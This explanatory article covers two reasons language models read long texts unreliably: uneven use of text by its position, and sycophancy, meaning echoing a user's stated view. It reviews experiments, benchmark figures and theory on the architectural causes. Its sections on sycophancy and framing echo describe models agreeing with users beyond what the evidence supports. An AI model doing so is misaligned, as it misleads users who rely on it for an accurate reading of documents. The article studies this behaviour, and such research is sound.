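# How language models weight long texts by position and echo their user's prior view

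## What does it mean for a language model to read a long text unevenly or to side with its user?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people now ask them to summarise whole reports or answer questions about them. Two tendencies affect how far people can rely on the results. The first, which researchers call position bias, is to make more use of a passage when it appears in one part of a long text than in another. The second, called sycophancy, is to lean towards an opinion that the user has expressed. Researchers can observe only the text that goes in and the text that comes out, so "reading" and "siding" are loose words for patterns in how the output depends on the input.

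### What reaches the model

Models process text in tokens, which are short words, parts of words or punctuation marks. As a rule of thumb, 100 tokens make about 75 English words, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, including the conversation so far and the reply it is writing. Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model of late 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, a 150-page report takes up about 60,000 tokens, or six per cent of the window. Even when a text fits in the window, the model may not use all of it equally well. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows.

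At each turn of a chat, the model's input is normally the whole conversation so far, including any pasted documents and the model's own replies, with the new message at the end. An opinion the user typed in the first message is therefore still in the input at the tenth. However, when a chat with Claude nears the limit of the context window, the software can replace earlier messages with a summary, and Claude's "projects" feature loads only the parts of a large collection that a search finds relevant. In both cases, the model may not receive a given page in its original wording.

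Attention is the operation that connects one part of the input with another. At each token, the model computes a weight for every token it can draw on, then combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In "The council closed the scheme because it cost too much", the model can draw heavily on "scheme" when it processes "it", and hardly at all on "council". The model repeats this operation through many layers, and training shapes how it sets the weights. Chat models generally also have a causal mask, which, as *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) explains, lets information flow only from earlier tokens to later ones. Order therefore matters, because the model can draw on an opinion while it processes a report only if the opinion comes first.

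### An official and a 150-page evaluation

Suppose a government official tells an assistant "I think the tutoring scheme failed", pastes in a 150-page evaluation of it and asks for the findings. The findings are mixed. The strongest favourable result is on page 70, about 28,000 tokens in, with more than 30,000 tokens after it. The assistant replies with a fluent page on poor attendance and high costs, and leaves that result out.

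That reply could omit the result for two reasons. The model may have left it out because of its position in the document, in which case an official who admired the scheme, or who had offered no opinion, would have missed it too. Or the model may have left it out because of what the official said, in which case anyone else would have received it, even though it was on page 70. These problems need different fixes, because rearranging the document does little about the influence of the opinion, and deleting the opinion does nothing about the influence of position. Both could also affect the same reply. An unfavourable reply doesn't prove sycophancy, since the evaluation may show, on balance, that the scheme failed.

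### Terms for the two faults

Much of the vocabulary for describing position effects comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which tested models of the GPT-3.5 generation. Primacy bias means that a model uses information near the start of the input more than the same information in the middle. Recency bias is the same advantage for information near the end. When a model has both, a graph of its accuracy against position is U-shaped. The dip in the U is called the lost-in-the-middle effect, where accuracy is lower when the needed information is in the middle than when it is at either end. Later work describes other patterns too. According to the review of earlier studies in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favour the start and others the end, and the bias also depends on the task. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs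 Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that the advantage of the start fades once the input fills more than half of the context window.

Sycophancy is agreement with the user, or flattery of the user, beyond what the evidence warrants. A model can do one without the other. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes echoing a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5 from calling the user brilliant, regardless of what the model then says about the sum. It counts an echo as sycophantic only if the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly, because otherwise the model might simply not know the answer. *ELEPHANT* (2025) more broadly defines "social sycophancy" as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the self-image that people value and defend in company. Unearned agreement does more harm than flattery to someone who wants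 a document analysed, because most readers can discount a compliment.

Framing echo means taking over the slant or assumptions of the user's wording, with or without open agreement. Had the official asked "Why did the scheme fail?", the assistant might have listed five causes, all accurately drawn from the evaluation, without endorsing the official's opinion. The reply would still take the failure for granted, and a check that looks only for phrases such as "you are right" would miss such framing. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar behaviour, "perspective sycophancy", and gives the example of a model that describes a news article through the user's political lens without affirming the user's politics. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also counts a reply as a shift towards the user if it proceeds as though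 a false premise were true or omits a correction.

### Confirmation bias without a belief

Many people would call the official's problem confirmation bias, a term with a fairly settled meaning in psychology. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) applies it to people who seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour their existing beliefs, their expectations or a hypothesis they are considering. Nickerson stresses that people usually do this unwittingly, unlike a barrister who builds a one-sided case on purpose.

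The classic demonstration is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The experimenter presents the numbers 2-4-6 and asks for the rule behind them, and participants can test their guesses by proposing other triples. People who suspect "successive even numbers" tend to propose more successive even numbers. The experimenter says "yes" each time, so they never discover that the rule is broader, such as "any numbers in increasing order". In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this puzzle to eleven language models and found the same habit. Those models were testing their own hypotheses, whereas in the tutoring case the hypothesis is the official's.

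Writers on AI also use "confirmation bias" for a model's siding with its user, but they define it without reference to psychology. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines it as a systematic tendency to amplify the framing or presuppositions of a user's prompt, a definition meant for systems that do not hold beliefs in the human sense. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) similarly mean a tendency to align with cues in the prompt. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) do speak of a model's "beliefs", but they mean the probabilities it gives when asked and assume nothing about inner states behind them. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7, then 0.95 after the user has merely endorsed it, the tendency is observable in its outputs, whatever the cause.

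In people, the effects of order and opinion are linked, because early evidence forms an opinion that colours how they read the rest. Nickerson describes an experiment by Peterson and DuCharme in which participants watched coloured chips being drawn from one of two urns. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, so the evidence was exactly balanced after 60, yet participants tended to stay with the urn that the early draws had suggested. The official's opening remark may affect a model in the same way, but testing this requires first measuring the effects of position and of the user's opinion separately.

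### Moving the passage and reversing the view

Researchers can test for position bias by moving a passage within a text and checking whether the model's answer changes. Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave models each question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. They then moved that passage and kept everything else the same. Reordering does not change the correct answer, so if accuracy falls, position is the cause. They also tested each model with no passages and with only the right one, as a floor and a ceiling for comparison.

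The official could run the equivalent test by making the same request with the favourable result on page 2, then on page 70, then on page 149. This is difficult with a real evaluation because its chapters refer to and build on one another. A passage that has been moved may no longer make sense, or may contradict a table that stayed in place. Experimenters often prefer stacks of unrelated passages for this reason, although these are less realistic.

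A stated view is an opinion, guess or framing that the user has expressed. To detect its influence on a model's answer, experimenters reverse the view and check whether the answer changes. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) derives this test from the meaning of sycophancy, because calling a reply sycophantic implies that the model would have answered differently had the user taken the other side, which a single transcript cannot show. Adas and colleagues told six models "I personally believe" followed by a statement or its opposite, on ten topics from abortion to gravity. They sent each prompt ten times because the same prompt can produce different replies.

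The pairing also supplies a baseline, because a model that ignores the user's view will match it exactly half the time. For example, a model that always answers that gravity makes objects fall agrees with the user who believes this and disagrees with the user who denies it. A match rate well above one half shows that the stated view is influencing the answers. The experimenter doesn't have to decide who is right, which is useful on a topic like abortion. In the tutoring case, the experimenter would send the official's message as written, then with "worked" in place of "failed", and ideally a third time with no opinion. Comparing the answers would show whether the model gives way to critics of the scheme, to its supporters or to both.

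Running the tests together shows whether the effect of the user's opinion depends on where the result appears. In an invented example, the reply mentions the favourable result in 90 per cent of runs when it is on page 2, whether the user has said "worked" or "failed". When the result is on page 70, the reply mentions it in 80 per cent of runs after "worked" and 40 per cent after "failed". The opinion therefore makes no difference at the start of the document but a difference of 40 percentage points in the middle. If the gap were the same on both pages, the two biases would both be present but would not interact.

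### When a different answer is the right one

Sometimes a model should change its answer in response to its user. The official may add that two thirds of the pupils had left the scheme by the last term, a figure missing from the evaluation, and a better reply would take this into account. *SWAYed by False Premises* distinguishes such new evidence or argument from a mere expression of certainty, such as "I am quite certain it failed".

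A bare opinion falls somewhere in between, because it can carry a little information. Atwell and colleagues point out that a rational agent would treat it as a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the size of the shift that evidence E warrants for a claim X:

P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the scheme failed, and that officials speak of failure in 80 per cent of cases where a scheme has failed and in 40 per cent of cases where it has not. The official's remark then raises the chance to 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. A model should therefore move somewhat towards the official's view, but one that jumps to 0.95 has overreacted. Such figures aren't available for real users, so Atwell and colleagues compare a model's answers when nobody has voiced an opinion, when an unnamed third party has, and when the user has. They interpret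 the extra movement for the user, compared with the third party, as sycophancy. The control is imperfect, as they partly concede, because quoting an outsider on only one side may hint at what the user thinks. An official who ran the scheme may also deserve more weight than a stranger.

The relevance of the official's opinion also depends on what they asked. If they asked whether the scheme failed, experience of the scheme is relevant. But if they asked what the evaluation finds and haven't read page 70, their opinion is not evidence of what that page contains. In document analysis, a model therefore has little legitimate reason to shift its answer toward the user's view.

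The model should still be open to correction. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, identify the fault as giving a user's assertion more weight than its evidence warrants. They judge each revision by the support available at the time, so a model gets no credit for accepting an unsupported claim that happens to be true. They also found that models that yield less to users tend to revise less when a reliable source corrects them. A steady score on the reversal test can therefore reflect either good judgement or resistance to correction, and distinguishing the two requires a further test with good evidence.

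Users may also ask for one side. A model that responds to "List the evidence in this report that the scheme failed" with a one-sided list is following instructions, much as Nickerson's barrister follows a brief. In its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) permits arguments for a single position on request. It also says that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not vary with the phrasing, and that the assistant should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. Adas and colleagues test these two situations separately, with one set of prompts instructing the model to support or challenge the user's view and another only mentioning the view before asking a question.

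Position can carry information. News reports usually put the main point first and evaluations usually open with an executive summary, so a reply that leans on the opening pages may be following the writers' own ranking. Moving the page-70 result into the executive summary would present it as a headline finding. Order also carried some information in Liu and colleagues' tests, since search results normally arrive with the most relevant first. When they put the distracting passages in random order and told the models so, the same trends appeared. A preference for certain positions is a bias if it persists when order means nothing. In a document with a meaningful order, some preference for the opening is reasonable, as long as the reply doesn't miss a result that bears directly on the question.

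Tone and emphasis are the most open to argument. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* does not count politeness, warmth or genuine agreement as sycophancy unless they make the reply less independent or less accurate. The assistant may acknowledge the official's disappointment and begin with what went wrong, as long as it still reports the page-70 result without overstating or understating it. It is less clear how prominent that result should be for a reader who mainly wants to understand a failure. Jain and colleagues say that deciding when such mirroring becomes excessive requires a normative judgement, and they regard measuring it as closely related to measuring personalisation, which many users want.

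## Do models use the start, middle and end of a long text equally well?

Language models did not use all parts of a long text equally well in 2023. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo questions with 20 Wikipedia passages each, it answered 75.8 per cent correctly if the passage containing the answer came first, 53.8 per cent if it came tenth and 63.2 per cent if it came last. Without any passages, the model answered 56.1 per cent correctly from its training alone, slightly more than when the passage with the answer came tenth.

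The other 19 passages made the task hard. A search system had picked them as the most relevant Wikipedia passages that lacked the answer, so they were usually about the right subject. When random passages replaced them, every model scored higher but still had trouble using the whole input.

The dip was much deeper in some models than in others. Claude-1.3's accuracy stayed between 55.9 and 60.1 per cent wherever the passage stood. LongChat-13B, an open model, fell from 68.6 per cent at the start to 52.5 per cent at the fifteenth place and barely recovered at the end. GPT-4, on a sample of 500 questions, did better than the others but had the same dip. Among Meta's Llama-2 models, the smallest did better only with passages near the end of the input, while the two larger ones did better with passages near either end. People who memorise a list also tend to remember the first and last items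 best, which psychologists call the serial-position effect. Liu and colleagues found the resemblance surprising, because attention can in principle reach any token in the input.

In a second test, which used almost no natural language, the researchers gave each model a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of long random codes and asked for the partner of one code. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and the open model MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the pair was in the middle. With 300 pairs, or about 15,000 tokens, the long-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 per cent accuracy at its worst position. It scored 100 per cent when the researchers stated the wanted code before the list as well as after it. The model could evidently retrieve a pair from the middle if it had the code while it processed the list. The same change made little difference to the Wikipedia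 questions, perhaps because they offered nothing as exact to match.

### The cost of length and the cost of position

A long text can defeat a model simply by being long, wherever the relevant passage is. Comparing different lengths at the same position isolates that cost, and the full results of Liu and colleagues allow this as well as the comparison between positions. These are the accuracies for the long-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo:

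| Passages | Average tokens | Answer first | Answer just before the midpoint | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 2,900 | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 4,400 | 73.4% | 50.9% | 63.7% |

Tripling the length lowered the model's score by 3.5 points when the answer came first and by 10.1 points when it was near the middle, but did not lower it when the answer came last. The gap between the first and middle positions therefore grew from 15.9 points to 22.5. The model scored 88.6 per cent when given only the passage with the answer, so adding nine distracting passages lowered its score by at least 11 points wherever the answer was placed.

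Longer inputs also helped little in a more realistic test, where a search system supplied the passages and several of them, or none, might contain the answer. Increasing the number of passages from 20 to 50 raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by only about 1.5 points, although the larger set included the answer to many more questions.

### Why later studies disagreed

Several later studies found no lost-in-the-middle effect, or found it at only one of the lengths they tried. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* attributes much of the disagreement to input length. Experiments that found the effect mostly used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while one that didn't find it used about 100,000. The tasks also differed. Some relied on the models' general knowledge, and others spread several pieces of evidence evenly through the text, which would tend to make any effect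 of position harder to detect.

Raw length is a poor basis for comparison, because a text of 32,000 tokens fills one model's context window and only a quarter of another's. The researchers therefore used relative length:

relative length = tokens in the input / tokens in the context window

They tested six open models at seven input lengths, from 6 to 100 per cent of each model's context window. Llama-3-70B and Gemma-2-27B had windows of 8,000 tokens, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen-2.5-32B had 32,000, and Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B had 128,000.

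The researchers used four datasets of 100 short puzzles each. One compares people by age, speed or height, and another places people in rooms with marble floors or green walls. A third requires the model to apply a rule to two facts, and the fourth follows objects as they move between boxes. They put the text of each puzzle at the start, middle or end of the input and filled the rest with irrelevant text. Half the answers were yes and half were no, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

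Three measures summarise the results. If A stands for accuracy at a given position, then:

primacy = A(first) − A(middle)

recency = A(last) − A(middle)

lost in the middle = primacy + recency if both are positive, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.90 at the start, 0.70 in the middle and 0.85 at the end. Primacy is then 0.20, recency is 0.15 and the lost-in-the-middle score is 0.35. Now suppose that a longer input lowers accuracy at the start to 0.65 and changes nothing else. Primacy becomes −0.05, recency is still 0.15, and the lost-in-the-middle score drops to 0. The model uses the middle no better than before. The score dropped only because accuracy at the start fell below accuracy in the middle.

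In the experiment, the lost-in-the-middle effect, averaged over models and datasets, was strongest in inputs that filled up to half the context window. The advantage of information at the start (primacy) held fairly steady until the window was half full and then dropped steeply, while the advantage of information at the end (recency) rose until that point and then levelled off. When the window was completely full, Llama-3-70B did best with information at the end and worst with information at the start. At that length, accuracy depended mainly on how far the information was from the end. The researchers found similar trends on a more realistic dataset of questions with retrieved documents.

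This explains how one study could find a dip at 6,000 tokens and another find none at 100,000. It also means that a model with no "lost-in-the-middle effect" can still neglect the whole first half of a text. The official's evaluation, at about 60,000 tokens, would fill 47 per cent of a 128,000-token window, so the model would use the result on page 70 less well than text at either end. However, the study included no window above 128,000 tokens, and the halfway mark may not apply to windows of a million.

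The researchers suspect that the dip is typical of short inputs because models train mostly on short texts. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* that even in a training run with 16,000-token sequences, 72.6 per cent of the training signal fell on tokens preceded by fewer than about 4,000 tokens from their own document.

### Finding a fact and reasoning from it

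A model that gives a wrong answer about a long text may have missed the relevant fact, or may have found it and reasoned badly. To tell these apart, *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* pairs a retrieval question with a reasoning question for each puzzle. For example, a text might state that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian. The reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which the model has to work out from both statements.

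Models that answered the retrieval question correctly were far more likely to get the reasoning question right. For Qwen-2.5-32B, reasoning accuracy was 82 per cent after a correct retrieval answer and 38 per cent after a wrong one. The difference was smallest for Llama-3-70B, at 76 per cent against 52. Position also affected reasoning much less when retrieval had succeeded. For some models, reasoning accuracy was then almost the same at every position, whereas after failed retrieval it dipped markedly in the middle.

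Most of the position bias in reasoning therefore seems to come from failures to find the fact. The evidence is a correlation, because the researchers asked the model the two questions separately and some puzzles might make both questions harder. They think that is unlikely, since the puzzles within each dataset were equally complex. If they are right, the official's assistant would probably reason well enough about the page-70 result once it had retrieved it, and a sensible first check is to ask the assistant what result is on page 70.

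### When the surrounding text looks like the target

Relevant text is easier to pick out from unrelated text than from similar passages, which are common in real documents. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from Chinese developers a school-level maths problem to solve, placed either in the middle or at the end of an input of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The rest of the input was similar problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. Each combination of position, length and filler had 50 problems.

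When the filler was solved problems and the problem to be answered came at the end, the models got between 86 and 100 per cent right at every input length, so length alone did them little harm. Moving the problem to the middle sharply reduced some models' accuracy. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 percentage points at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000, where its accuracy fell from 96 per cent to 8. The table shows the change in accuracy from end to middle at 64,000 tokens, with each developer's older model above its newer one.

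| Model | Accuracy at the end, solved filler | Change in the middle, solved filler | Change in the middle, unsolved filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | −88 | −94 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | −32 | −54 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | −34 | −48 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | +2 | −50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 0 | −22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | −4 | −18 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% | −6 | −36 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | +2 | −34 |
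| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94% | −94 | −88 |

Three of the four newer models had almost no position bias when the filler was solved problems, but all four still lost between 18 and 54 points when it was unsolved problems. A test that used only solved problems would have suggested that GLM-5.1 no longer had a position bias. Filler made of unrelated prose did little harm to most of the older models. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 2 points higher in the middle than at the end. Qwen 2.5-7B, the smallest model, was the clear exception and lost about 30 points.

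Among the five older models, 76 per cent of wrong answers matched the correct answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle, against 22 per cent when it was at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because the answers are often small whole numbers, but the rise to 76 per cent suggests that the models were often answering the wrong problem. In one condition, with 8,000 tokens of solved filler, every wrong answer from Qwen matched the answer to the last filler problem.

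Zhang and colleagues checked that the models could still do the maths by leaving the problem in the middle and adding a copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. Putting both copies in the middle was less reliable, raising Kimi k2.5 from 40 to 92 per cent and MiMo-v2-Flash from 22 to 70 per cent but leaving Qwen at 4 per cent. At 64,000 tokens, four older models had lost accuracy. The copy at the end fully restored it for only two of them and left the others 10 and 12 points short.

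The copy shows that long filler had not destroyed the models' ability to solve the problem. It reveals less about why they failed when the problem was in the middle, since a model could ignore the first copy and answer the second. The researchers make a similar point and advise against treating the copy as a practical fix. They also concede that the results with unsolved filler may reflect confusion between similar questions more than position. In a list of unsolved problems, the last is the natural one to answer, while one in the middle looks like those around it.

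The samples were also small. With 50 problems, an accuracy of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points. When the problem was placed in the middle of unsolved problems, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was 76 per cent with one random selection and 90 per cent with another, so its 22-point loss could be much smaller. The largest losses are too big to be explained by sampling error. But the experiment never put the problem at the start, so it cannot show whether these models have a U-shaped curve or only favour the end. On multiple-choice science questions, all nine models also did worse in the middle at 8,000 tokens, though only Qwen's loss was statistically significant under the researchers' strict threshold.

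An evaluation of a tutoring scheme probably resembles the similar filler more than the unrelated prose. It may report attendance, costs and test scores for dozens of schools in much the same wording. An assistant could then report a neighbouring figure instead of the right one, which is harder for the official to notice than an omission.

### What ordinary test scores leave out

Developers publish many test scores with each new model, but few would reveal whether the model uses some parts of a long text better than others. Zhang and colleagues examined 11 popular tests of long inputs. Only two make position a main variable, and both mainly test retrieval. The better known is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence at different positions in a long text. Six others use natural documents and leave the relevant passage where it occurs. The remaining three control position only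 in part or as a side issue. None of the 11 varies position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks.

The researchers then checked which results the developers of the four newer models had reported. The main results tables included none of the 28 possible entries for long-context tests, one for each of seven test families on each model. They included 20 of the 28 for seven tests of coding and computer use.

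An average score can also hide the pattern, even when a test covers long inputs. If a third of the questions are about the middle of a text, a model with 95 per cent accuracy at both ends and 65 per cent in the middle scores 85 per cent overall. A model with 85 per cent accuracy throughout gets the same score, although the official would want to treat the two models' summaries differently.

### The strongest models of 2026

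The leading models can now find a specified item in a very long text almost perfectly, which they could not do in early 2026. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.2 had near-perfect retrieval scores up to 256,000 tokens, the limit of its window, and GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million tokens but scored lower beyond 256,000. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra has since been tested on OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark, which hides eight similar items in a long conversation and requires the model to reproduce one of them. It scored 100 per cent on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent on inputs of 512,000 to a million.

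Scores this high leave little room for position bias on the same task. If the items are spread evenly through the text, the score in the middle third would still be about 89 per cent even if all 3.7 lost points came from there. By comparison, GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 54 per cent in the middle of a 3,000-token text.

Models still do worse on longer texts when they have to do more than find something. In GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, the model gets a list of the links in a large network and has to trace them. Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens when it only had to find which points link directly to a given one, according to the website Agentpedia, which draws on Anthropic's published evaluation. When it had to follow links outward step by step, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1 at the same two lengths.

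Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, found the same contrast across 30 models. On inputs of 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all scored close to the maximum on recall, where the answer is somewhere in the text. They did much worse on state tracking, which requires applying a long series of changes to a starting position. In one task, the model reads a description of 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, followed by thousands of swaps, and must say where the balls on one table have ended up. On this and two similar tasks, the leading models often did no better than simple guessing strategies. The researchers had told the models not to use code, which would have made the task easy.

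Scores on these tasks clearly fell as the text got longer. Each score is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all models and lengths. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 fell from 2.07 to 1.28 on state tracking, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 2.04 to 0.52. In pattern learning, the model predicts something like a chess player's next move from past games. Most models got worse at this at the longest lengths, even though more text should help because it contains more examples.

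These losses come from length, or from the extra work that length brings, because a single missed swap anywhere in the list can make the answer wrong. When Yen and colleagues rearranged the buy and sell orders in a simulated market to run from newest to oldest, the scores of the models they checked mostly changed by less than 3 points.

The number of tokens is only a rough guide to difficulty. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models a list of about 26,000 random letter strings, or 128,000 tokens, and asked them to find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. GPT-5.4 succeeded 92 per cent of the time when allowed to reason at length. When the strings were shorter, so that 60,000 fit in the same number of tokens, its success rate fell to 10 per cent.

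The arrangement of the text also mattered, not just the target's position. The researchers added eight decoys, each a run of five strings with two neighbours in the wrong order. They either scattered the decoys through the list or grouped them around the target. They also repeated the test on word lists from real documents, with somewhat longer runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the models' reasoning set to high.

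| Text and decoys | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, no decoys | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Random strings, scattered decoys | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings, grouped decoys | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Real documents, no decoys | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Real documents, scattered decoys | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| Real documents, grouped decoys | 93 | 68 | 56 |

Among random strings, eight scattered decoys cut the scores of three leading models of early 2026 to almost zero, while the same decoys grouped together did no harm. Jain and Velingker suggest that a cluster stands out as a region the model can find and then examine closely. The drop was much milder in real documents, where two of the three models did as well with scattered decoys as with none. Many of the failures also came from a 16,000-token limit on the models' output, including their reasoning. With a higher limit, GPT-5.4's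 score on the basic task rose from 62 to 92 per cent. The target's position was random in every case and the scores average over it, so the results concern layout and effort and don't test the U-shaped curve.

For the official, it matters whether the request specifies what to look for. "What does the evaluation say about reading scores in year 8?" resembles the retrieval tests, and a leading model of late 2026 should answer it about equally well whether the answer is on page 2, page 70 or page 149. "What are the findings?" gives the model nothing specific to match, so it has to choose which of many similar results to include. The closest experiment is the one with similar filler, where newer models still lost up to 56 points in the middle. It didn't test any Claude, GPT or Gemini models.

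## Why does position matter to a model?

A model could make less use of the middle of a text because of its architecture, the fixed sequence of operations that turns input into output. Researchers have proposed four architectural causes: the causal mask, residual connections, rotary position encoding and attention sinks. A rival explanation is that the pattern comes from what training rewarded. A calculation with three tokens can show how the first two architectural causes work.

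### The causal mask gives early tokens more routes

The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In a hypothetical two-layer model that only averages, each token takes equal shares from every token it can draw on. In the first layer, token 1 stays the same, token 2 becomes half token 1 and half token 2, and token 3 becomes a third each of tokens 1, 2 and 3. The matrix M records these shares, with one row per token. Multiplying M by itself gives the shares after the second layer.

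| Row of the matrix | M (one layer): shares of tokens 1, 2, 3 | M² (two layers): shares of tokens 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 3/4, 1/4, 0 |
| Token 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 11/18, 5/18, 2/18 |

The last row matters most, because a model predicts the next token from the final state of the last one. In the second layer, token 3 takes a third of each token's first-layer state. Those states already contain token 1 in the proportions 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so its total share is:

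1/3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11/18

Token 2 gets 1/3 × (1/2 + 1/3) = 5/18, and token 3 gets 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/18. Although no layer gave any token extra weight, the first has 61 per cent of the influence and the last has 11 per cent. Token 1 reaches the output by three routes, token 2 by two and token 3 by one. The first token's share rises to 79 per cent with three layers and 99.8 per cent with ten.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the same thing happens when attention is not uniform. In a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share of every token's state approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. For any later position j, the share after t layers is at most

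C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The proof works because softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, never produces a weight of exactly zero. No route from the first token ever closes completely, and every extra layer adds more routes. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the process without stopping it.

The researchers also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item in a list of eight and give its label. The match was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so the training data favoured no position. Adding layers still strengthened the networks' preference for earlier items.

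The theorem cannot fully describe real models, because it rules out any advantage for tokens at the end of a text. The output of large models still depends heavily on recent tokens, even though these models have dozens of layers.

### Residual connections protect the latest token

Real models add each layer's result to its input instead of replacing the input. This residual connection carries a copy of each token's state forward. If half of each layer's output is the copy and half is the attention average, the matrix becomes N = ½I + ½M, where I is the matrix in which every token keeps only its own state.

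| Row of the matrix | N (one layer): shares of tokens 1, 2, 3 | N² (two layers): shares of tokens 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | 7/16, 9/16, 0 |
| Token 3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 23/72, 17/72, 32/72 |

The last token now depends 32 per cent on token 1, 24 per cent on token 2 and 44 per cent on token 3, which is a U shape. Token 1 still has the most routes to the last token, but token 3 keeps two thirds of its own state at each layer.

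The U shape is fragile, however. With four layers and the same half-and-half split, the first, middle and last tokens get 56, 24 and 20 per cent, so the last token gets less than the middle one. If attention supplied only a tenth of each layer's output, the shares after four layers would be 13, 11 and 76 per cent. The shape depends on how much each layer copies, which varies between models and between layers.

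Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, therefore measured the split at every layer of ten pretrained models. They multiplied the resulting matrices, using more realistic attention patterns than a plain average, to predict how much each position influences the output. They then measured the actual influence by calculating how much a slight change to each input token would alter the probability of the predicted next token. Their main test averaged this over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens each.

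The researchers compared the predicted and measured profiles by calculating how far influence would have to move along the text, on average, to turn one into the other. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the distance was 9 per cent of the text's length. It was 60 per cent when they assumed a half-and-half split at every layer, and 62 per cent when they left out residual connections. They also strengthened or weakened attention relative to the copy in six models. In all 24 comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether the start or the end would gain influence. This is better evidence of a cause than a close fit, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

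The measured splits come from trained models, so the theory does not show that architecture alone produces the U. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, raises this objection and looks at models before any training. Their weights are random, which makes attention nearly uniform, as in the three-token example. For a long text and H layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at a fraction x of the way through is:

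influence(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

In theory, a token's influence on the output of a one-layer model is the same at every position. With more layers, influence rises ever more steeply towards the start of the text, and residual connections add a separate spike at the final token. Chowdhury measured influence in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model on inputs of 2,048 tokens and found a lopsided U-shaped curve that closely matched the theory. Untrained GPT-2 models also had a lopsided U-shaped curve.

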